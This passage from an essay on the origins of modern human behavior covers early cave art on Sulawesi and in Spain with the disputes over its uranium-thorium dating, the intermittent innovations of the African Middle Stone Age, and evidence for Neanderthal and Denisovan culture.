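The oldest known picture of a recognizable subject is also on Sulawesi, on the wall of a cave called Leang Karampuang. It shows three human-like figures with a pig. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024) dates it by the calcite crust that formed over the paint. Water leaves uranium in the crust, and the uranium decays into thorium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the crust formed. The painting underneath must be at least as old as the crust, so it is more than 10,000 years older than the Swabian figurines.

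The painting is hard to reconcile with a revolution in Africa at 50 ka. If *Homo sapiens* painted it, people were already making pictures thousands of kilometers from Africa before that date. Defenders of a sudden change could date the change earlier, but it would then no longer coincide with the European sequence that inspired the model.

A nearby rock shelter has a break in its archaeological record much like those in European caves. Burhan, Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*, found that by about 40 ka a new way of life had replaced an older one based on simple cobble tools. The site's first ornaments and art belong to the newer phase. They suggest that modern humans may have displaced an older human species. Yet the Leang Karampuang painting, in the same district, is at least 11,000 years older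 than the break. If modern humans made both the painting and the later ornaments, the break shows when they took over one shelter, not when they reached the island or began making art.

In January 2026 Griffith University announced a still older find, a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old on Muna, a small island off southeastern Sulawesi. Someone had narrowed the fingers of the outline, making it look like a claw. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* reports that a stencil nearby is about 60,900 years old. Water could later wash uranium out of the calcite and make it seem too old. This would affect the outer layers most, making them appear older than the layers beneath, but the researchers found no such reversal.

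The bigger dispute is about who made the stencil. The research team attributes it to *Homo sapiens*, but John Hawks, in *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi*, objects that the team treats the art itself as evidence that modern humans were there. He thinks an older human population more likely made it, possibly Denisovans, an extinct group related to Neanderthals, because toolmaking on Sulawesi did not change until about 40 ka. His evidence is also limited, because only one site on the 174,000-square-kilometer island, Leang Bulu Bettue, has a dated record covering most of the period, and Muna lies off a different part of Sulawesi. A hand outline is also weaker evidence of a modern human artist than a scene with several figures.

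The research team also argues that the artists were closely related to the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians, and that the find supports the settlement of Australia by 65 ka instead of around 50 ka. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Sümer and colleagues, because Aboriginal Australians also have Neanderthal DNA from the mixing at 49 to 45 ka. If the hand on Muna belonged to a *Homo sapiens*, that person probably came from an earlier population that left little or no ancestry in people alive today.

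## Early innovations in Africa and their repeated loss

The people who brought modern behavior to Europe had learned it elsewhere, so European caves cannot show how it began. In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) therefore searched the African record for the traits that had supposedly appeared at 50 to 40 ka. They found many of these traits tens of thousands of years earlier, in the Middle Stone Age. Africans in that period made blades, bone tools and very small stone tools, hunted selectively, took food from the water, prepared pigment, decorated objects and traded over long distances.

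The traits of modern behavior did not appear together, contrary to the human revolution model. They appeared at sites far apart in space and time, beginning with the first Middle Stone Age tools, which McBrearty and Brooks put at 300 to 250 ka. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people gradually assembled modern behavior in Africa and later took it to other regions, a view called the gradual accumulation model.

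McBrearty and Brooks also argued that the first lag was largely a product of the revolution model, which made the earliest modern Africans look primitive. They noted that Middle Stone Age tools appear at about the same time as fossils that some researchers assign to a separate species, *Homo helmei*. If those fossils belong in *Homo sapiens*, our species and Middle Stone Age toolmaking began together. The Florisbad skull, on which *Homo helmei* was based, now seems too young to support this, but the fossils and tools from Jebel Irhoud are old enough.

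That argument removes the gap between the origin of the species and its first modern-looking behaviors, but it does not explain why those behaviors took so long to become common. Discoveries since 2000 have confirmed that many of these behaviors are very old, but have also shown that people often stopped practicing them.

### Pigment and distant stone at Olorgesailie

Some of the oldest evidence comes from Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* (Brooks, Yellen and colleagues, 2018) dated several sites there to between about 320 and 295 ka. The occupants made points and prepared cores, got red pigment from iron-rich rocks, and used some stone from at least 25 to 50 kilometers away. According to *Complex behavior arose at dawn of humans*, this stone included obsidian, a volcanic glass that breaks to a very sharp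 edge, and the occupants also used black pigment.

Fifty kilometers is a few days' walk, so the toolmakers could have fetched the obsidian themselves. Trade would be more significant, because it would mean they had peaceful dealings with other groups. The pigment may not have been used for color, since people have also used ochre in glue. No one has found the toolmakers' bones, so they may not have been *Homo sapiens*.

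### Heated stone and glue

Pinnacle Point, a group of caves on the south coast of South Africa, provides early evidence that people used fire to change a material. People were gathering shellfish there by about 164 ka, and they made some of their tools from silcrete, a hard rock made of grains cemented by silica. *Fire as an engineering tool of early modern humans* (2009) reports that they had heated most of their silcrete tools from about 72 ka, and some as early as 164 ka. According to UNSW's *Fiery imaginings 72,000 years ago* (2009), they heated the stone to between 300 and 400 °C. Archaeologists had thought this technique began in Europe 25,000 years ago.

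Heating drives water out of silcrete and closes its pores. Cracks then travel through the stone more evenly, so the toolmaker can strike flakes with smoother surfaces and sharper, straighter edges.

Stones also burn by accident, for example when someone lights a fire on top of old rubbish. To show that heating was deliberate, archaeologists look for stones that people went on flaking afterwards. The clearest examples have a rough scar from before the heating next to a smooth one from after it. Most pieces have only one kind of scar, and a smooth scar may just mean the stone was fine-grained.

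Delagnes, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Early Evidence for the Extensive Heat Treatment of Silcrete*, dealt with this by making a reference collection for Klipdrift Shelter, a site on the same coast. They gathered silcrete nearby, struck a flake from each block, heated the block to 450 °C and struck another. They then compared these flakes with every silcrete artifact longer than 2 centimeters from a layer about 65,000 years old. They found that toolmakers there had heated silcrete extensively, early in working it, mainly to make blades.

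Evidence from South Africa's west coast makes natural fires an unlikely explanation for the wider pattern of heated silcrete. Between 130 and 119 ka, toolmakers at Hoedjiespunt heated about two-thirds of their silcrete. At nearby Duinefontein, where the tools are between 400,000 and 200,000 years old, none of 200 silcrete pieces shows signs of heating, although bushfires must have burned there too.

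*Fire as an engineering tool of early modern humans* concludes that heat treatment required sophisticated knowledge of fire and advanced cognitive ability. How much planning it required depends on the method. Some researchers think that people buried the stone in sand under a fire so that it would warm slowly, while others think that they put it among the embers. Delagnes and colleagues favor the simpler method, because heated pieces from Diepkloof, another South African shelter, have a residue that indicates direct contact with embers. In experiments, silcrete also needed much less careful temperature control than flint. Even so, the toolmaker had to risk shattering a usable stone in the fire to get better flakes later.

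Toolmakers also used fire to make glue for hafting, or attaching a stone tool to a handle or shaft. In *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/’hoan San*, Wadley, Trower and colleagues (2015) watched present-day hunters in Namibia make two glues from a single plant each and a third from latex mixed with burnt grass. Middle Stone Age people made mixtures too. Small stone tools from about 60 ka at Umhlatuzana Rock Shelter, in eastern South Africa, have traces of resin or gum mixed with ochre.

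Gum on its own tends to dry brittle and soften when damp, but adding a powder such as ochre can make it tougher. The maker has to collect the ingredients, mix them in the right proportions, warm them without burning them, and have the stone and shaft ready before the glue sets. The work is useful only once the weapon is complete, so archaeologists often cite hafting as evidence of planning. But people can follow a recipe without knowing why it works, so glue is better evidence that they could carry out and pass on a long sequence of steps than that they understood materials in the abstract.

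### Beads, drawings and a child's grave

The oldest known shell beads come from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco. *Early middle Stone Age personal ornaments from Bizmoune Cave, Essaouira, Morocco* (Sehasseh, Fernandez and Kuhn, 2021) describes 33 of them, many from deposits at least 142,000 years old, roughly twice the age of the beads from Blombos. If the first lag runs from Jebel Irhoud to the earliest ornaments, the Bizmoune beads shorten it from 245,000 years to about 173,000.

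The largest collection of beads from the African Middle Stone Age comes from El Mnasra, a cave near Rabat. *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (Campmas, Lebon and colleagues, 2026) describes 281 small seashells from a single layer, which began to form between 115 and 94 ka and stopped between 102 and 74 ka. Such shells often wash up with holes already in them, so a hole does not prove that anyone wore the shell. The researchers therefore looked for other signs of use and found worn edges, rubbed patches or pigment on 154 of the shells.

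Red ochre, holes and wear tend to occur together on the shells. Of the shells with ochre, 89 percent have holes and 28 percent have patches worn flat, compared with 70 and 11 percent of those without. The ochre probably rubbed off skin or hide onto the beads while people wore them. Some shells without holes also show wear, so people may have tied them on or attached them to clothing. People collected the shells empty from the beach, whereas the shellfish they ate came from the rocks, so the shells were not leftovers from meals.

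Blombos in South Africa has a wider range of finds. A museum text on Google Arts & Culture describes ochre-stained abalone shells from layers about 100,000 years old, which archaeologists interpret as kits for mixing paint. About 73,000 years ago, someone at the cave drew crossed red lines on a silcrete flake with ochre. Others cut similar lines into ochre. Because the pattern was both drawn and cut, it is unlikely to be accidental scratching, although nobody knows whether it had a meaning. The way people strung their beads also changed over time, either because fashions changed or because a different community moved in.

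People buried a child about two and a half to three years old at Panga ya Saidi, a cave near the Kenyan coast. *Earliest known human burial in Africa* (2021) dates the grave to 78.3 ± 4.1 ka. The child lay in a pit with its legs drawn up, a position that Live Science's *Oldest deliberate burial of a human in Africa discovered* compares to sleep.

The oldest known African burial is puzzlingly recent, since *Homo sapiens* was burying people outside Africa by about 120,000 years ago. People in Africa may usually have treated their dead in other ways. But the Max Planck Society's *Oldest human burial in Africa* describes the early African evidence as scarce and often ambiguous, so older graves may be missing from the record.

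### Poisoned arrows at 60,000 years ago

Bone points made in southern Africa between about 70 and 60 ka closely resemble the poisoned arrowheads of recent hunters. One from Klasies River, on the south coast, has a black coating that looks like poison, but *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons* notes that nobody has established what the coating contains. Until 2026, the oldest direct evidence of poisoned arrows was less than 7,000 years old.

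In *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa*, Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard (2026) tested residue on ten small quartz tools from the 60,000-year-old layer at Umhlatuzana. Five contained buphanidrine, a toxic plant compound, and one of these also contained a related toxin. The chemical match was good for two tools, fair for one and weaker for the other two. Both compounds were also present on four South African arrowheads from the 1770s and in fresh sap from *Boophone disticha*, known locally as the poison bulb.

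The evidence suggests that the toolmakers used the sap as a poison and not just as glue. Ju/'hoan hunters make arrow glue from a related bulb, but that bulb may contain the second toxin without buphanidrine, which was on all five tools. Of the likely plants, only the poison bulb has a well-documented history as an arrow poison. The best-preserved tool has damage along its sharp edge consistent with use as an arrowhead, and a reddish residue along the opposite edge, where it would have fitted into a shaft.

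The poison is some of the strongest evidence for planning from this period. The poisoned arrows of recent southern African hunters do not kill at once. The animal runs for several kilometers, and the hunters may track it for a day or more. Isaksson and colleagues argue that the hunters at Umhlatuzana must have understood this delay, and that such hunting requires self-control, working memory and reasoning about an unseen cause. They infer the hunting method from the tools' similarity to later arrowheads, because the chemistry cannot show how the poison was used. Most hunters could also have learned about the poison from others rather than discovering it themselves.

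### The Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort

Many of the southern African finds belong to two toolmaking traditions that spread across much of the region. Each is named after the place where archaeologists first recognized it.

| | Still Bay | Howiesons Poort | Following period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate date | 77 to 70 ka | 66 to 59 ka | After 59 ka |
| Typical stone tools | Narrow points shaped on both faces | Small blades and crescents with one edge blunted for hafting | Points shaped mostly on one face, with few blunted blades |
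| Other finds | Beads and engraved ochre at Blombos | Engraved ostrich-eggshell flasks, bone arrowheads and arrow poison | No tradition of engraved flasks |

The dates are approximate, and those from individual sites vary more widely. American Scientist's *Human History Written in Stone and Blood* describes the Still Bay points from Blombos as finely shaped, and they must have taken considerable skill to make. Toolmakers stopped making them, and those of the later Howiesons Poort made small inserts for composite weapons instead. This change in technology was not necessarily a decline, since several small, replaceable pieces may serve a hunter better than one fine point.

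The end of the Howiesons Poort looks more like a loss. People had been engraving eggshell flasks, probably for carrying water, across 600 kilometers from the southern Cape to the deserts of southern Namibia, but this tradition ended. Heat treatment continued but became less common. *Variability in Silcrete Heat Treatment at Klein Kliphuis Shelter, South Africa* reports that toolmakers at the site heated about 85 percent of their silcrete during the Howiesons Poort and about 60 percent afterwards.

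In *Did climate change make Homo sapiens innovative, and if yes, how?*, Wilkins and Schoville (2024) distinguish an invention, which is a new idea, from an innovation, which is a new idea that other people have adopted. Archaeologists are unlikely to find anything that only one family ever made. The innovations they find had already spread to some extent, so if one later disappeared, at least one whole community stopped practicing it.

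### Varsche Rivier

Varsche Rivier 003, a rock shelter in the dry west of South Africa, shows that some innovations came and went even before the Still Bay. In *Environmental influences on human innovation and behavioural diversity in southern Africa*, Mackay, Armitage and colleagues dated its lowest excavated layers to about 92–80 ka and found three practices there that were rare or unknown at other sites of the time.

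Excavators at the shelter found 21 pieces of ostrich eggshell with small, deliberate chips, many of them arranged in an arc. If the arcs were once complete circles, they would have been openings about 24 millimeters across, a suitable size for a flask. Mackay and colleagues could not confirm that the pieces came from flasks. If they did, the method was unusual, because other Stone Age flask makers in the region ground the openings smooth.

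The occupants also used fire in an unusual way, to shatter blocks of silcrete. They picked out small angular fragments, struck two or three flakes from each and threw the rest away. Such fragments account for 62 percent of the silcrete cores in the lowest layers. Toolmakers at Pinnacle Point had heated silcrete to make it flake better, but those at Varsche Rivier seem mainly to have used heat to break it up. They also carried limpets and mussels, or perhaps only the shells, at least 45 kilometers from the sea.

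After about 80 ka, all three practices disappeared or became very rare at the shelter. Plant remains show that summer rain became scarcer around the same time. During the earlier phase, none of six sites within 100 kilometers had stone technology similar to Varsche Rivier's. The Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort later reached Varsche Rivier too, and its stone tools then resembled those of sites farther south.

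### Why innovations disappeared

Archaeologists have four main explanations for such losses, and each predicts something different about the record.

If population collapse caused the losses, sites should become fewer and smaller when the innovations disappear, and the crafts hardest to learn should disappear first. Mathematical models show how a shrinking population could lose skills. Wilkins and Schoville discuss a proposal by the archaeologist Stanley Ambrose that the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, chilled the climate and killed much of humankind. Ambrose also counted fewer African sites after 71,000 years ago than before. But people on South Africa's south coast seem to have survived the eruption without much trouble, and its timing doesn't match the losses described here, since Toba erupted during the Still Bay and several thousand years before the Howiesons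 Poort. A smaller, local collapse remains possible but would be much harder to detect.

If groups lost contact, a style shared over a wide area should break up into local ones, and some innovations should survive in isolated places. Mackay and other colleagues had earlier proposed that groups in southern Africa were in closer contact between about 71 and 59 ka than before or after, which fits the wide spread of the Howiesons Poort. But evidence from Varsche Rivier shows that people could innovate without such contact, and Mackay and colleagues now reject the idea that widespread interaction was a main driver of innovation there.

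Contact between groups might still have helped people keep their innovations. A few bad years can end a technique known in only one district, but neighbors can reintroduce one known across a region. This could explain why the practices at Varsche Rivier did not last. It explains the end of the engraved flasks less well, because people had made them across 600 kilometers. Either contact would have had to fail across most of that area at once, or each group would have needed its own reason to stop.

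The third explanation is that people's needs changed. If so, losses should follow changes in climate, food or available stone, and people should take up a technique again when it becomes useful. Heat treatment fits this well. Schmidt and Mackay (2016), in *Why was silcrete heat-treated in the Middle Stone Age?*, found that toolmakers at Mertenhof Rock Shelter may have heated silcrete when finer stone was hard to get. The timing at Varsche Rivier also fits, but it is not obvious why less summer rain would make people in a dry region give up water flasks, if that is what they were.

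Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. One study reviewed by Wilkins and Schoville matched both the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort to wetter periods. Another, at Blombos and Klipdrift, found that changes in plants, rainfall and sea temperature did not coincide with changes in beads, ochre or tools. Changed needs may therefore explain why people gave up particular techniques, but not why the two traditions rose and fell.

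The last explanation is that the losses are not real, and that archaeologists have dug too few sites or dated them badly. If so, the gaps should fill in as they do more work, and some have. Finds at Bizmoune greatly extended the known history of beads. Excavations in the southern Kalahari showed that people more than 600 kilometers inland were collecting crystals and using ostrich eggshell about 105,000 years ago, although archaeologists had associated such early innovations with the coast. At Varsche Rivier, the first dates had made the Howiesons Poort layers look unusually young, until Mackay and colleagues redated them to between about 72,000 and 56,000 years ago, in line with most other sites.

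Poor preservation could also explain the missing flasks. Flask fragments are rare even in large collections of eggshell from much later periods, and their worked edges are easy to overlook. People may also have switched to containers that rot, such as skin bags.

The sequence at El Mnasra has a similar weakness. Only nine possible ornaments come from its later Middle Stone Age layers, and Campmas and colleagues suggest that bead-making there was an "ephemeral" custom. But the layer with the beads is also the cave's richest Middle Stone Age layer, so the decline may partly reflect fewer finds of every kind. The sea also fell further as the ice sheets grew, probably leaving the beach farther from the cave.

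Poor preservation or a small sample is much less likely to explain the disappearance of heat-shattered stone at Varsche Rivier. Stone does not rot, and the lowest layers yielded 3,062 flaked stone artifacts and the layers above them nearly 25,000. If people had kept using the technique regularly at the shelter, the excavators should have found plenty of evidence for it. At least one loss was therefore real, though perhaps only local, and people could easily have replaced the lost technique with another.

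### A patchy record and the human brain

Mackay and colleagues offer two interpretations of innovations that seem to have appeared only briefly. One is that people could already invent things but could not yet pass them on reliably, perhaps because their language was less effective than ours. The other is that incomplete preservation makes the innovations look more short-lived than they were. The first interpretation leaves room for a late change in the brain that improved people's ability to keep innovations, not their ability to invent them.

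Scerri and Will found no complete modern package in the African record, and they reject any direct link between that record and a simple change in the brain. They also reject the idea that modern behavior accumulated gradually across the whole of Africa, which is close to what McBrearty and Brooks concluded. Scerri and Will point to long periods in which little changed and people did not build on what earlier groups had done. In their view, the link between modern anatomy and modern behavior also weakens as far back as 300 ka.

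The losses count against the simplest version of the brain hypothesis, in which a mutation made people inventive. Their descendants would have inherited the mutation, so something else must explain why techniques disappeared. That cause, whether isolation, a lack of need or bad luck, could also explain why the same techniques had not appeared earlier. This does not rule out a mutation that improved language or copying. But if such a mutation had been enough to make innovations accumulate, they should have accumulated wherever people carried it. Some West Africans kept making Middle Stone Age tools into the Holocene, and nobody proposes that their brains differed from those of the first farmers.

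## Neanderthals and Denisovans as a comparison

If a mutation around 50 ka first made modern behavior possible in *Homo sapiens*, other kinds of human should have been incapable of it. Neanderthals and Denisovans are the best test of this, because their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago.

If Neanderthals did something that archaeologists count as modern, they and *Homo sapiens* may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. One lineage may also have acquired it from the other through interbreeding or imitation. In any of these cases, the ability was not unique to *Homo sapiens*. Even Neanderthals who only imitated their neighbors must have been able to learn what they copied.

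If both lineages inherited the ability from their common ancestor, it is more than 500,000 years old and long predates Jebel Irhoud, which makes the lag longer. The archaeologist João Zilhão draws this conclusion and thinks the two groups "must have been cognitively indistinguishable" (quoted in ZME Science, 2018). That is a lot to infer from a few shared behaviors, especially since the two groups had been in contact. Hawks, in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, describes genetic evidence that people from Africa interbred with Neanderthals around 250,000 years ago and contributed about 6 percent of the later Neanderthal genome. The geneticist David Reich has proposed that the newcomers also brought prepared-core toolmaking, better hafting and greater use of fire. A Neanderthal find younger than 250,000 years therefore cannot show by itself that an ability came from the common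 ancestor.

### Fire, stalagmites, tar and string

People were making fire at Barnham in eastern England about 400,000 years ago. Excavators found baked clay, flint hand axes cracked by intense heat, and two fragments of pyrite, according to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). Pyrite gives off sparks when struck against flint. The excavators think people brought it to the site to make fire and may have understood its properties (Nature Asia, 2025).

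Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* attributes the fires at Barnham to Neanderthals, although the site has no human bones to confirm this. The next oldest evidence of the technique, from northern France, is only about 50,000 years old. People may have lost fire-making and reinvented it during the intervening 350,000 years, or most of the evidence may have disappeared.

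Neanderthals also built two rings from about 400 pieces of broken stalagmite in Bruniquel Cave in southwestern France, more than 300 meters from the entrance. The larger ring is almost 7 meters across. Jacques Jaubert and colleagues (2016) dated the rings to about 176,500 years ago by dating the last layers that grew before the stalagmites broke and the first that grew over them afterwards. Only Neanderthals are known to have lived in Europe then. The builders needed light to work by, and some of the pieces have traces of fire. Nobody knows what the rings were for, but building them probably required several people to cooperate.

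The evidence from glue is harder to interpret. Two stone flakes from Campitello in Italy, about 200,000 years old, have birch tar on them. Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2019 that tar collects on a stone next to burning bark and can be scraped off, so toolmakers did not need to heat the bark in a specially built airless structure, as archaeologists had long assumed. In 2023 they compared two lumps of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany with tar that they had made by several methods. The lumps most resembled tar made underground with little oxygen. They argued that Neanderthals had developed this method from simpler ones, which would make it an example of cumulative culture. Two lumps are weak evidence of how the method developed, although researchers can learn from them how the tar was made.

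A piece of string about 6 millimeters long survived on a stone tool at Abri du Maras in southeastern France. Bruce Hardy and colleagues (2020) found that its maker had twisted three bundles of bark fiber in one direction and then twisted them together in the other, which stops a cord from unraveling. The tool is between about 52,000 and 41,000 years old. Archaeologists attribute the string to Neanderthals because of the kind of tools found with it, but *Homo sapiens* may already have visited the region. String almost always rots, so a whole craft can easily vanish from the record.

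### Shells and ornaments

People left pigment-stained shells at Cueva de los Aviones, on the southeastern coast of Spain, more than 115,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* is known to have reached western Europe. Some of the shells have holes, but the sea may have made them, so the pigment is better evidence of use.

The Châtelperronian, a toolmaking tradition in France and northern Spain from about 45 to 40 ka, includes more elaborate ornaments. At Grotte du Renne in central France, excavators found pierced animal teeth and ivory ornaments in layers that also contained Neanderthal remains. But the ornaments may have slipped down from later layers, or Neanderthals may have learned to make them from *Homo sapiens*, who had reached Europe by then. If they learned from *Homo sapiens*, the ornaments could not be used to date the ability to invent such things, but Neanderthals would still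 have seen a use for ornaments and been able to learn the craft.

### The age of the Spanish cave paintings

The most disputed evidence is red paint in three Spanish caves. In *U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin of Iberian cave art*, Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues (2018) dated it to before 64,800 years ago. They used the uranium-thorium method, which other researchers also used to date the paintings on Sulawesi.

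A new crust contains almost no thorium, and one form of it, thorium-230, builds up as the uranium decays. In the simplest case the age of the crust, *t*, follows from

R = 1 − e^(−λt)

where R is the radioactivity of the thorium-230 divided by that of the uranium-238, and λ is the decay rate of thorium-230, which loses half its atoms in about 75,600 years.

At Ardales, in southern Spain, one sample of crust from above the paint had an R of 0.488, which gives an age of about 73,000 years. The water had left some extra uranium-234, which decays into thorium-230, and correcting for this lowers the age to 69,100 years. Correcting for thorium carried in by dirt lowers it to 68,100. Hoffmann and colleagues then subtracted the margin of error and reported a minimum age of 65,500 years for the paint, which is older than the crust by an unknown amount.

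Critics have proposed reasons for lowering the oldest dates. The table shows how far the minimum age falls under a stricter treatment of each sample.

| Cave | Painting | Reported minimum age | Minimum age under a stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Pasiega | Ladder-like sign | 64.8 ka | 53.0 ka, leaving out the innermost sample |
| Maltravieso | Hand stencil | 66.7 ka | 55.2 ka, using the next-oldest sample instead |
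| Ardales | Paint on a curtain of stalagmite | 65.5 ka | 59.0 ka, using an unrealistically large correction for dirt |

All these dates are earlier than the best-documented *Homo sapiens* in Europe, at about 47 ka. The reported dates are also at least 10,000 years earlier than the disputed child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin, though the stricter date for La Pasiega is not.

The more serious objection is that the crusts may have lost uranium, a possibility the researchers on Muna also had to check. White, Bosinski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art* that thin crusts in wet places can lose uranium. By the formula above, a 40,000-year-old crust that had recently lost a third of its uranium would appear about 67,000 years old. None of the corrections in the table accounts for such a loss.

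In *Reply to comment on “U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin”*, Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues answer that they tested for uranium loss by dating several layers of the same crust. The layers became older toward the paint, as expected, whereas uranium loss would probably have scrambled the order. White and colleagues reply that steady loss would preserve the order, because the inner layers have had the longest time to lose uranium. The test can therefore detect irregular loss but is less useful for detecting slow, regular loss.

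White and colleagues want researchers to check the dates with a second method, citing Nerja, another cave in southern Spain, where two methods disagreed. Uranium-thorium dating gave an age of 60,000 to 56,000 years for a crust over a red dot, but radiocarbon dating gave about 34,000 to 27,000 years for the same crust. The mismatch shows that at least one method failed, but not which one. *The nature and chronology of human occupation at the Galerías Bajas* notes that bacteria or handling could have added younger carbon to the crust, and that the Nerja team took only one sample for uranium-thorium dating, so they could not check the order of the layers.

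At La Pasiega, the crust on the left side of the sign is at least 64,800 years old, but a crust on the right side is only about 3,000 years old. Both minimum ages can be correct, since a crust can start to grow at any time after someone paints the wall. White and colleagues still reasonably ask why one crust is so much older than others that look like it. They also compare the sign with similar three-part rectangles in nearby caves, which have been radiocarbon-dated to between 19,000 and 17,000 years ago. La Pasiega seems the weakest of the three cases, partly because its oldest sample has a margin of error of almost 15,000 years.

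In *The age of hand stencils in Maltravieso cave (Extremadura, Spain)*, Standish, Pettitt and colleagues resampled the spot on the stencil that had given the oldest date, a minimum of 66,700 years. They found paint beneath the crust that continued into the visible outline of the hand, which answered a doubt about whether the crust covered the stencil. But the new samples gave minimum ages between 46,600 and 16,500 years. They attribute this to having enlarged the original hole, which mixed in younger crust. That is plausible, and a younger minimum does not contradict an older one, but the resampling did not reproduce the original result.

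At Ardales the crust is relatively clean, and the main question was whether people had applied the red color. Critics suggested that it was natural or that someone had brushed against the rock. In *Response to Aubert et al.’s reply*, Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues describe thick patches of pigment deep in narrow folds, surrounded by fine splatter. In experiments, blowing paint onto a surface produces this pattern. This is good evidence that people applied the paint deliberately, but it does not rule out uranium loss.

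*Formation processes, fire use, and patterns of human occupation* argues that skeptics apply a double standard, because they accept similar dates for paintings in Indonesia, where the artists could have been *Homo sapiens*. White and colleagues say the Indonesian samples are better because researchers there cut through the whole crust and dated layers less than half a millimeter thick. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid cutting through the paint because it would damage the art.

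More samples from France might help show who made the earliest cave art, but a French heritage commission stopped all such sampling in 2013. By then, Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained dates of more than 74,000 years at Grotte des Merveilles, and they could not return to check them. National Geographic's *The debate over who made the earliest cave art is heating up* (July 2026) still treated the question as open and raised the possibility of identifying the painters from DNA.

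Neanderthals probably made some of these marks, but until another method confirms their dates, Bruniquel is safer evidence of what Neanderthals did underground. If the dates are right, the makers of the hand stencils must have prepared pigment and carried a light into the cave. The meaning of the stencils, if any, is as uncertain as that of the engraved ochre at Blombos.

### Denisovans

Archaeologists know much less about Denisovans, whom geneticists identified in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia. The cave's earliest stone tools, between about 250,000 and 200,000 years old, include prepared cores, and the sediment around them contains Denisovan DNA. In China, sites between 180,000 and 70,000 years old have prepared cores, hafted tools and ochre. Hawks attributes these finds to Denisovans, but that attribution is less certain than the one for the early tools at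 Denisova Cave.

Hawks uses this evidence against Reich's proposal. Denisovans seem to have received less African DNA than Neanderthals did, yet they used many of the same techniques. They may have learned these techniques from neighbors or invented them separately, so similar tools do not require a large movement of people.

It is uncertain who made the pierced teeth, bone points and polished stone bracelet found in the upper layers of Denisova Cave. Some archaeologists have credited them to Denisovans, but Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* also used the cave. Neanderthals and Denisovans interbred there or nearby, since one bone belonged to a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. Most of the human remains are small fragments, and burrowing animals or frost may have moved objects between layers. DNA in sediment shows who was present at about the time a layer formed, but not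 who dropped a particular pendant. Sediment from layers with ornaments also contains *Homo sapiens* DNA.

Hawks sees no clear technical difference between the cave's Denisovan and Neanderthal layers, so archaeologists cannot identify the makers from the tools either. A more direct method is to recover DNA from an ornament. Elena Essel and colleagues (2023) did this with a pierced deer tooth from the cave and found the DNA of a *Homo sapiens* woman who had handled or worn it. But that pendant is only about 25,000 to 19,000 years old, so it does not show who made the earlier ones.

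### How Neanderthal culture differed

Neanderthals did many of the things *Homo sapiens* did, but seem to have done some of them rarely. White and colleagues describe Neanderthal symbolic objects as "exceedingly rare and often ambiguous", and nobody has found a Neanderthal carving or painting of an animal. Over 130 European cave paintings have direct radiocarbon dates, and none is older than 38,000 years, although radiocarbon dating works on material up to about 50,000 years old.

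Neanderthal culture also varied less from place to place. Shea writes in American Scientist that archaeologists can easily tell whether an Upper Paleolithic bone point or bead came from Spain, France or Germany. Earlier European stone tools have a narrow range of simple forms, and a skilled modern toolmaker can copy any of them within minutes. Neanderthals did adopt some new practices, but there is little sign that later generations kept building on them.

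It is fairer to compare Neanderthals who lived 100,000 years ago with *Homo sapiens* in Africa at the same time than with Upper Paleolithic Europeans. Those African populations also made few ornaments and lost several of their innovations. As Hoffmann and colleagues note, at least 50,000 years separate the first symbolic objects in Africa from the first known pictures of recognizable subjects there. The lack of Neanderthal animal paintings is therefore weak evidence of a different mind, unless one draws the same conclusion about the people of Blombos. The African record of early beads, engravings and bone tools is still larger and more varied than the Neanderthal one.

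### Minds, numbers and missing evidence

Poor preservation could explain why so few Neanderthal ornaments survive, but it does not explain the contrast with Africa well. Archaeologists have dug in Europe for longer and more intensively than in Africa, so they should have had a better chance of finding Neanderthal beads. Gaps in the record much better explain why so little is known about Denisovans, whose probable range in Asia has few well-dated sites.

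Population size is a more promising explanation. Geneticists can estimate it from a single person's DNA, because everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent. Long stretches where the two copies match show that the parents were close relatives. Many shorter matching stretches suggest that the population had been small for a long time.

Kay Prüfer and colleagues (2014) found that the parents of a Neanderthal woman from Denisova Cave were as closely related as half-siblings. A woman from Vindija in Croatia had no such recent inbreeding, but her low genetic diversity suggests a long-term population of only about 3,000 breeding adults. The actual number of Neanderthals alive at any time was probably larger than this genetic estimate.

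Laurits Skov and colleagues (2022) studied a Neanderthal group from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia that included a father and his teenage daughter. The group's DNA fits a community of about 10 to 20 people, in which many of the women had come from other communities. Some Neanderthals were more isolated. Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin, belonged to a lineage that had exchanged no detectable genes with other known Neanderthals for about 50,000 years.

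Groups this small and isolated could easily have lost crafts. Mathematical models support the general idea, and such losses would explain why Neanderthal innovations are real but scattered. But the *Homo sapiens* at Ranis also belonged to a small, isolated population. Causation could also run the other way, with poorer tools or weaker ties between groups keeping populations small.

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* differed in skull shape and genes, and they may have differed somewhat in cognition too. Such a difference might have affected how well Neanderthals taught, planned or cooperated with strangers, even though they could twist string and build inside dark caves. To isolate its effect, archaeologists would need to compare Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in equally large and connected populations, but no known Neanderthal population was large enough.

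## Measured rates of change in stone tools

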